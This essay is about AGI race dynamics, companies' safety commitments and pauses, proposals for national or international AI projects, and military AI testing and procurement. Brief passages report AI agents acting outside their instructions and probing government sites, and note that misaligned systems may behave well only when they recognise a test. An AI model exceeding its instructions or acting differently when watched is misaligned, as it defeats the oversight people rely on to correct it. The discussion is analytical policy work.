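*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its limited money, staff and chips between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI kills everyone but delays its arrival. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

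Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing to AGI even though the winner can expect to end up worse off than if nobody built it. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe costs everyone 10, and there is a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. On average, the winner gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 and each loser gets −2. Everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each company would rather build it than have a rival do so. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this explains why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can.

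Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer companies than this critical number, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because they can increase both safety and speed. If there are more, it makes a catastrophe more likely. So a limit on chips could lower the risk in a crowded industry and raise it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

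In the model, a government can also lower the risk without taking over the industry, by entering the race with a public project that puts safety first. That project might build the first AGI itself, and private companies may respond to its entry by being more careful. A company that convincingly commits to going slower can have a similar effect on its rivals.

These results depend on companies believing that being first is extremely valuable and that spending resources on safety slows them down. They also depend on the public project staying cautious after it falls behind, when its government will be most tempted to change the project's instructions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such policies help in some environments.

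### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic has described its own position in much the same terms as the race models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that promise. The company explained that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

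Under an appendix to the policy, Anthropic would still delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it needs time to match them. If only one competitor introduces a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay to do so.

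Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the first, which closely resembles the d/e rule, Anthropic commits to being as careful as its lead allows. The appendix includes no commitment to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation Armstrong and colleagues find most dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition when it announced the new policy. It wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements at all.

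In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought, because the second version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. After a negative first reaction, they came to see the revision as more honest, although they worry that competitors will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

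The policy's history also includes some evidence against the race models. Anthropic hoped that publishing the first version would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. By March 2026 eleven other companies had done so, according to Williams and Freund. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company has no reason to copy a competitor's precautions, because they only slow a team down. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards when it revised the policy. But Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long term.

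OpenAI's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the models, because it paused some training while its competitors kept going. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the company's newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when the paper was published. OpenAI had recently had a serious security incident, and early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

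OpenAI paused model training in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) links the decision to growing reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions.

These pauses may have cost less than they appear to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customers' products continued in August. Experts told Fortune that investigating the security incident had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. The delay to research may have cost much more, but outsiders can't calculate that cost. OpenAI also had its own systems to protect, so ordinary business incentives could explain a short pause after an accident.

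Outsiders also can't check why a company paused. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collects sceptical reactions. Some people suspected marketing, and others asked whether safety might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Liu also cites reports that investors were disappointed by OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion. The pause looks more sincere because a company that is behind commercially has more to lose from a delay, but such a company also has more reason to want an excuse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down only when a commitment is credible, and a pause that nobody can verify isn't a strong signal of commitment.

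### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI both want all developers to be made to slow down. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their systems safe, and that countries coordinate their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but he also wanted widely mandated safety standards and international coordination. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared standards existed.

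More than 1,100 people at AI companies had already signed an open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

These calls may be self-serving, since rules that established companies can afford may shut out newcomers. But the models also suggest that companies that want to be careful would make such calls, because a company unwilling to slow down alone may be willing to if its rivals must too. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies have a selfish reason to support regulation, because common rules reduce the pressure to give up safety.

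The "prisoner's dilemma" in Axios' headline is a situation in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. If AI companies were in one, any agreement would need strict enforcement, because everyone would cheat if they could. A trust dilemma is easier to solve because each side would rather hold back as long as the others do, and races only because it expects them to race. Verification can solve it by showing each side that the others have stopped. OpenAI's pauses suggest that companies don't always treat racing as the best choice, though a two-week pause in part of the training is weak evidence.

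Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, doubts that companies can slow down even if they want to. Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, and the leading companies must earn a profit on it. They were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations based on the expectation that their models will keep improving. An American slowdown would probably need the support of President Trump, who had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and ruled out slowing the technology.

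### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have to take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Part of the argument is that if a foreign government can steal a company's model weights, the company loses its lead and any time it hoped to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner also valued the lead itself, because a project needs more than a few weeks' lead to be able to slow down at the most dangerous stage. In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, both points are about making d larger.

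Anthropic's February announcement gives the security argument some support. It quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A government could provide some of that help without owning the project, but it could more easily impose military secrecy on its own staff than on a company with customers and foreign investors.

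But a large lead doesn't make a project careful. The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a national AI project, and Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's finding that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear Germany would lose the war. The project did investigate the worst danger, which was that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller feared this and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. These showed that it was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Few outsiders could have intervened. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

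Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that companies are no better at using a lead for safety, and may be worse, because their investors want a return. A government can order its own project to wait without shareholders' permission, but it can also order the project to hurry, and the Pentagon often prefers speed. The argument for a national project therefore assumes that the government's leaders will use a lead for safety.

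The other serious objection is that a US project openly aimed at beating China would give China a strong reason to start or expand its own. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI scientist who signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared the present race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Aschenbrenner's side would answer that China will compete anyway, so the US might as well have the larger lead. As the merger example showed, this answer works only if the project increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases the enmity.

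A single government project would end competition between that country's companies but not between countries. It would make little difference to safety if the closest rival were already foreign and merging the companies didn't increase their lead over it. It would help most if the main competitors were all in one country, because it would end the race between them. Even then, someone would have to prevent the project from taking risks for other reasons, such as a political deadline.

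### The case for widely owned companies

Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, prefers to leave AGI with regulated companies that people all over the world can invest in. This would partly continue the present system. Governments could stop dangerous products, or even suspend development until the companies met safety standards, but they would promise not to seize the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

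International ownership is meant to reduce enmity, because a country that owns part of the winning company gains something from the win. Its politicians and rich citizens may own shares too. Bostrom points out that a US national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. Such a project would not necessarily spread ownership more equally than a company. On a scale where 1 is complete inequality, Bostrom estimates about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for existing share ownership worldwide.

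Bostrom mentions 20% as a possible limit on one country's holding. In the race model, suppose a rival state starts with e = 1, buys 20% of the leading company and cares only about the profits. The leader's success is then worth 0.2 to the rival instead of nothing, which lowers e to 0.8. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.25. This small improvement fits Bostrom's expectation that shares might make rivals somewhat less urgent but wouldn't now persuade them to abandon their projects.

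A state that fears military defeat will also care about much more than dividends. The US could refuse to sell it the best systems, or break its promises and take over the company. Bostrom admits that rivals may run their own projects for these reasons, but replies that they would have even more reason to do so if the leading project were American and closed to them. To make the promises more believable, the company could put data centres in several countries and set up its computers to stop unless enough governments regularly sent a coded signal. It isn't clear why the US would accept such a system for technology it considered vital to its defence.

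Wide ownership doesn't determine how many companies there should be, and Bostrom takes no position on the number. If several compete, each can still lose ground by pausing. A government could license only one, which would remove that problem but create a monopoly with enormous power. Bostrom suggests that the government and the company could then check each other, since both would have significant power and ordinary laws would protect the company's independence. A national project would lack this division of power.

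Regulation may also be too slow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, begins *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. To address this, Bostrom proposes putting government representatives inside the companies or giving an oversight board continuous access. The closer a company's ties to the government become, the more it resembles a national project and the less foreign shareholders can trust its independence.

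### International projects and treaties

Other proposals would have countries build AGI together. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund and run jointly. A "CERN for AGI" could be fairer than a national project, and other great powers might accept it more readily. But Bostrom objects that it could take years to set up, and that staff from many countries would make it easier to steal a model before anyone had made it safe. It would also end the race only if it were the only project in the world. Countries would have to ban their own companies and national projects from building AGI, which neither the US nor China seemed close to accepting in 2025.

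Intelsat, the international consortium that built a satellite communications network from the 1960s, offers a more commercial model. Member countries were shareholders, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested in the system and used it. Its success shows that governments can run a profitable technical project together. But it didn't become the single global project, because the Soviet Union and its allies built a competing network, Intersputnik. Two projects may still be better than a dozen, and the US gradually gave other members more control as Intelsat grew.

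Countries could also agree to limit dangerous development without building anything together. This would address competition most directly, because a country could slow down without handing the lead to another. Aschenbrenner called such a treaty "fanciful" because, if two governments both understood how powerful AGI would be, he thought each would have too much to gain by breaking it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him and disputes the argument that an arms race forces everyone to continue.

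Supporters of a treaty reply that a state has much less to gain from cheating if the winner might lose control of its own AI. They also think inspectors could detect a violation, since a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from ordinary civilian AI. The need for huge amounts of computing power should help inspectors today, but it will help less if researchers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

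## What makes a military careful or careless with AI?

A government project would be only as careful as the people in charge of it, and they already control much military AI. The US armed forces are the easiest to study because the Pentagon has published its rules for autonomous weapons and Congress's auditors have examined how it tests what it buys.

### Why an army wants AI that works

A faulty weapon can kill the soldiers who use it, so armed forces have a direct interest in reliability. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, in a June letter that weaker reviews of autonomous weapons could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces, so enemies would have a reason to trick hastily fielded systems into causing such an accident.

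Armed forces also have their own reasons to worry about some kinds of misalignment, because commanders want control. An attack depends on each unit doing its part at the right time, and a weapon that picks its own targets or doesn't stop when ordered could ruin the plan or start a fight nobody wanted.

Militaries don't have quarterly revenue targets and can keep a weapon in testing for years without going bankrupt. But a slow programme isn't necessarily careful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its 2026 review of weapons programmes that the Pentagon still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

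These incentives protect the military's own side best. When a weapon kills a foreign civilian, most of the harm falls on people outside the military. A host country can respond by closing a base, as Gallego feared, but a village in an enemy country has no such leverage. The law of war also protects the villagers, but in practice they depend largely on the attacking military to enforce it against its own members.

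### From prototype to the field

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't ban either type.

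Suppose the army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy radar trucks and attacks them without asking anyone. It would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. The army needs approval before formal development. Three senior officials (the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the drone will stay within the area and time its commander intends, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that there is a plan for testing. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
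2. Developmental testing shows whether the drone meets its specification. Engineers might measure how far away it can recognise a radar truck, whether rain confuses it, and whether it obeys an order to break off.
3. Operational testing means trying the drone under realistic conditions, normally with ordinary troops operating it. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", so people playing the enemy might jam its signals or disguise a fuel lorry as a radar truck. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
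4. The army needs a second approval before it fields the drone. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment now replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review, and whether programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.
5. The army must monitor the drone in service and retest it when its software changes. If a new version has substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings, it needs both approvals again.

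The main advantage of these steps over market pressure is that they don't depend on a customer noticing a fault. They also involve people from outside the programme, who have less reason than its managers to overlook a problem. A realistic operational test may even help detect misaligned systems that behave well when they recognise a test, because they would find it harder to distinguish from real use.

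The directive requires developers to reduce attacks on unintended targets to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It doesn't demand the lowest possible risk, because a weapon that never fires would meet that standard. The officials who approve the weapon decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What the directive leaves out

Many systems don't need the two senior approvals. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, although they still need testing. Supervised systems that defend a ship or base by shooting down incoming missiles are also exempt, provided they target equipment and not people. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons.

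The last exclusion matters most for current AI. Software that analyzes surveillance data and recommends targets to an officer may largely determine who is attacked, but the weapon then used still counts as semi-autonomous because the officer approved the target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

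An officer's approval is a weak safeguard if the officer has no time to think. In September 2026, months after the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. They worried that AI leaves people less time to intervene, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

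The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing rules, and under a recent defence law the Pentagon must tell Congress whenever anyone uses it.

Critics find the approach too permissive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credits the Pentagon with being serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems. The rule on human judgment depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which the US government has described as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation.

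Nobody outside the government can easily judge how strict the reviewers are. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the US is developing lethal autonomous weapons. There is also no public count of the weapons that reviewers have rejected or sent back, so the directive is better evidence of the Pentagon's standards than of how well it follows them.

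### An overdue revision

The directive may not last in its present form. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Nearly three weeks after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still treated the 2023 text as the rule in force. The Pentagon could have issued a revision without publicising it, though it must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

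Trump's order could lead to looser or merely different rules. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and directs officials to write standard methods for testing it.

Some members of Congress want to make the existing reviews harder to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law in June that would make them a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and operators would need a way to stop them. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which might reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone is killed. The same committee also urged the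 Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

### Speed as policy

Hegseth had already put speed first in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memorandum doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers would take it to mean AI systems behaving as intended, but in an office memorandum it could also mean agreement between departments. Either way, Hegseth accepts more risk in return for speed and sets no limit on that risk.

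Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning Pentagon rules that Congress hasn't put into law. He wants to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. The board might be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, because it is a department policy. However, the strategy doesn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. The board can't waive tests that a statute requires, or the law of war.

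The strategy also weakens the argument that armed forces are free from commercial deadlines. Leaders of the main AI projects must report every month on how fast they are deploying systems, and the Pentagon's AI office ranks a wider set of projects by "speed and impact". Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and will review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. A project could fall in the ranking if its leader delays a system to test it properly, much as a company loses sales when it delays a product.

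This pressure has continued. A November memorandum requires a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, only a year after Hegseth announced it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners expect to use the secretary's existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation in time. But the preference for speed predates Hegseth. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the January document as the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years.

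There is a safety argument for developing military AI quickly, because long reviews can also endanger soldiers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that speed "defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Ukraine, armed forces have adapted their drones and software within days. A drone with year-old software may fail against a new form of jamming, and soldiers relying on it may die.

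Hegseth ranks the risk of delay above the risk of imperfect alignment for every system, but which risk is greater depends on the system. A late update to an anti-jamming program could cause more deaths than a few bugs would, while a late update to a program that summarises supply reports would probably cause none. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, no later update can undo the harm.

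Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting rules would save as much time as its supporters hope. A small change to a machine-learning system's training data can change how it behaves, so testers have to examine each new version. This can take longer than building the next one. A review that starts only when the weapon is ready always lags behind development, and any fault it finds may force engineers to redo several later versions.

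One proposal is to place legal and military advisers inside defence companies to review AI systems during development. This could catch some faults while they are cheap to fix. But companies would decide for themselves whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it, so the proposal would mostly help companies that are already careful.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The army, navy and air force run their own operational tests, but they also want the weapons and have often spent years on them. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge the weapons independently. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that monitors government waste and misconduct, attributes the decision to failures such as those of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in combat with deadly results.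 Soldiers can't switch to another manufacturer when their rifles jam, so somebody has to find the fault before the army issues the rifle.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered this office to cut staff and any work that the law didn't require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' figures. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the order left it with 30. It had been overseeing 173 weapons programmes and dropped 90 of them. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

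Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the changes to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. The Pentagon added that the office would return to the role Congress had given it, and that the services deserved "greater trust", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Congress set up a second set of testers because it didn't trust the first enough, although having both check the same weapon can waste money.

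GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Senior civilians who had dealt with military leaders on more equal terms lost their posts, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that quotes the audit.

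Oversight is thinnest on the Pentagon's fast track, called the middle tier of acquisition, which lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to field a weapon within about five years. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had received $10.6 million two years earlier to expand this work. Its staff worried that the services might choose the fast track to avoid certain tests.

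Directive 3000.09 applies on the fast track too, so an autonomous weapon must go through realistic testing whether or not the office oversees it. When it doesn't, fewer independent people can confirm that the tests took place and were hard enough. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes.

The audit is better evidence of lost capacity than of harm. People whose office has just lost most of its posts have reason to emphasise the damage, and hidden faults may take longer than a year to appear. The figures also cover all types of weapons, so they don't show how many AI systems went without independent oversight.

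Outsiders will find it harder to follow what happens next. The Pentagon became less open again in August, when it scrapped its public reports on weapons testing (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Armed forces have a good reason for some secrecy, since an enemy could use a public list of a weapon's faults to defeat it. But secrecy also protects officials who approved a bad weapon, and it prevents other developers from learning from the failure. By contrast, when a company sells a faulty chatbot, millions of users can post the evidence online.

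### Can a chatbot's model meet a weapon's safety standard?

Armed forces increasingly use foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that these models fall short of the safety thresholds that defence systems normally have to meet. Engineers developed such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer terms and tests, and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They call this "safety revisionism" and expect it to damage US security.

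Some arithmetic shows how demanding an established threshold can be. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to follow Military Standard 882E, which sorts hazards by their severity and probability. On the standard's example scale, the rarest hazards have less than a one in a million chance of occurring during a system's life. Suppose a developer tries to show something easier, that a model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one less than once in a million sightings. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

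(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The developer therefore needs to run about 3 million tests without a mistake. To finish within the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new model, it would have to run 100,000 a day, then start again with the next model. The lorries, weather and camouflage in the tests would also have to resemble those in the next war, which nobody can know in advance. Current models still fabricate information, so Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is well founded for any foundation model that makes lethal decisions alone.

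Their case is weaker for a model that is only one part of a system. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases and a human reviewer misses one mistake in 100, a mistake gets through once in 100,000 cases. If the reviewer is rushing and misses nine mistakes in ten, one gets through about once in 1,100 cases. So the system's safety depends heavily on whether the reviewer has time to disagree, which was the worry at the September hearing.

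Under the military standard, an official with enough authority can accept a risk that engineers haven't been able to remove, so the threshold isn't an absolute ban. GenAI.mil also doesn't need to be as reliable as a weapon when someone uses it to shorten a memo.

Supporters of military AI would add that people make mistakes too. The US government argued in 2018 that automatic target identification could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. A model that fails the one-in-a-million test might still make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier. That would be a good reason to use it, but testers would again be needed, to measure both error rates under the same conditions. Hegseth attached no error rate to his phrase "imperfect alignment", and Khlaaf and Myers West object to this sort of vagueness.

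### What outsiders know about China

US officials often justify speed by saying that their rivals are less careful. In his June order, Trump asserts that competitors have used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he names no country and gives no evidence. The Congressional Research Service lists the state of competitors' autonomous weapons among the questions Congress might want to ask.

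In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if it had all of several features, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it had started. The ban would therefore leave China free to build an autonomous weapon with an off switch. The paper states a diplomatic position and doesn't describe the tests that a Chinese weapon must pass.

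Purchasing records are more direct evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, examined 343 AI contracts from China's armed forces and state-owned defence companies. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, so the Chinese military also relies on commercial developers. But the records are from 2020, before the current generation of models, and they don't show how carefully the military tested the products or how often they failed.

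Nobody can tell from public evidence whether China's military is more or less careful with AI than America's, though intelligence agencies may know much more. American officials deciding whether to shorten a test have to guess, and the more careless they assume China to be, the stronger the case for hurrying will seem.

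## What happens to safety when a military buys AI from companies?

The Pentagon gets its strongest AI models from companies, so it influences the models' safety mainly through procurement, the process and contract terms a government uses to buy things. An ordinary customer uses a chatbot on the developer's terms, but a buyer with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend can write its own terms, test the product before accepting it, and go to a competitor if the seller objects.

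This power can make AI safer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support top-secret projects, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also tested each new version of Claude before anyone could use it in operations, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Few consumers could demand such checks. A company that tightens its security to win such a contract may also protect the models it sells to everyone else.

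The same power can remove safeguards. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave well, monitors conversations and sometimes intervenes, and makes customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the monitoring only records risk scores and can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The company therefore has no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the military, and no direct way to find out whether the military is following it. This leaves the military to detect its own misuse, although there are good reasons not to let a contractor read secret prompts.

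Hegseth's January strategy used the military's purchasing power mainly to get AI models quickly and use them freely. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Pentagon will make its target of deploying new models within 30 days a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that wanted two more months to test a military version would be at a disadvantage. Officials also had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The firm expects that language to conflict with common commercial safeguards and suggests that companies may need separate products for the military.

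### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It had imposed both limits throughout its work with the Pentagon. Its military policy already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

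Distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a military contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeal. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

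On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile labelling Claude's supplier a security risk with forcing it to supply Claude because the model is essential.

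Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to their military work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they didn't reach one.

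### Who should set the rules?

Trump and Hegseth argued that the president and the voters should decide how the armed forces fight, not "unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and another company might use the same power for worse reasons, such as to stop the US from defending a country its owner dislikes. Critics of military AI can distrust companies too. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote a warning that foundation models fall short of defence safety standards, objected to letting AI companies judge risks with "life-or-death consequences".

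The government also worried about delays in combat. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, and an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for an answer. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told a court that Anthropic might well add "new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

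But "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the executive branch's own reading of the law, not directly to voters, and the law may not cover what AI has made possible. Anthropic argued that existing law hadn't anticipated AI surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that Congress should set the limits. That would answer the democratic objection without giving a company a veto.

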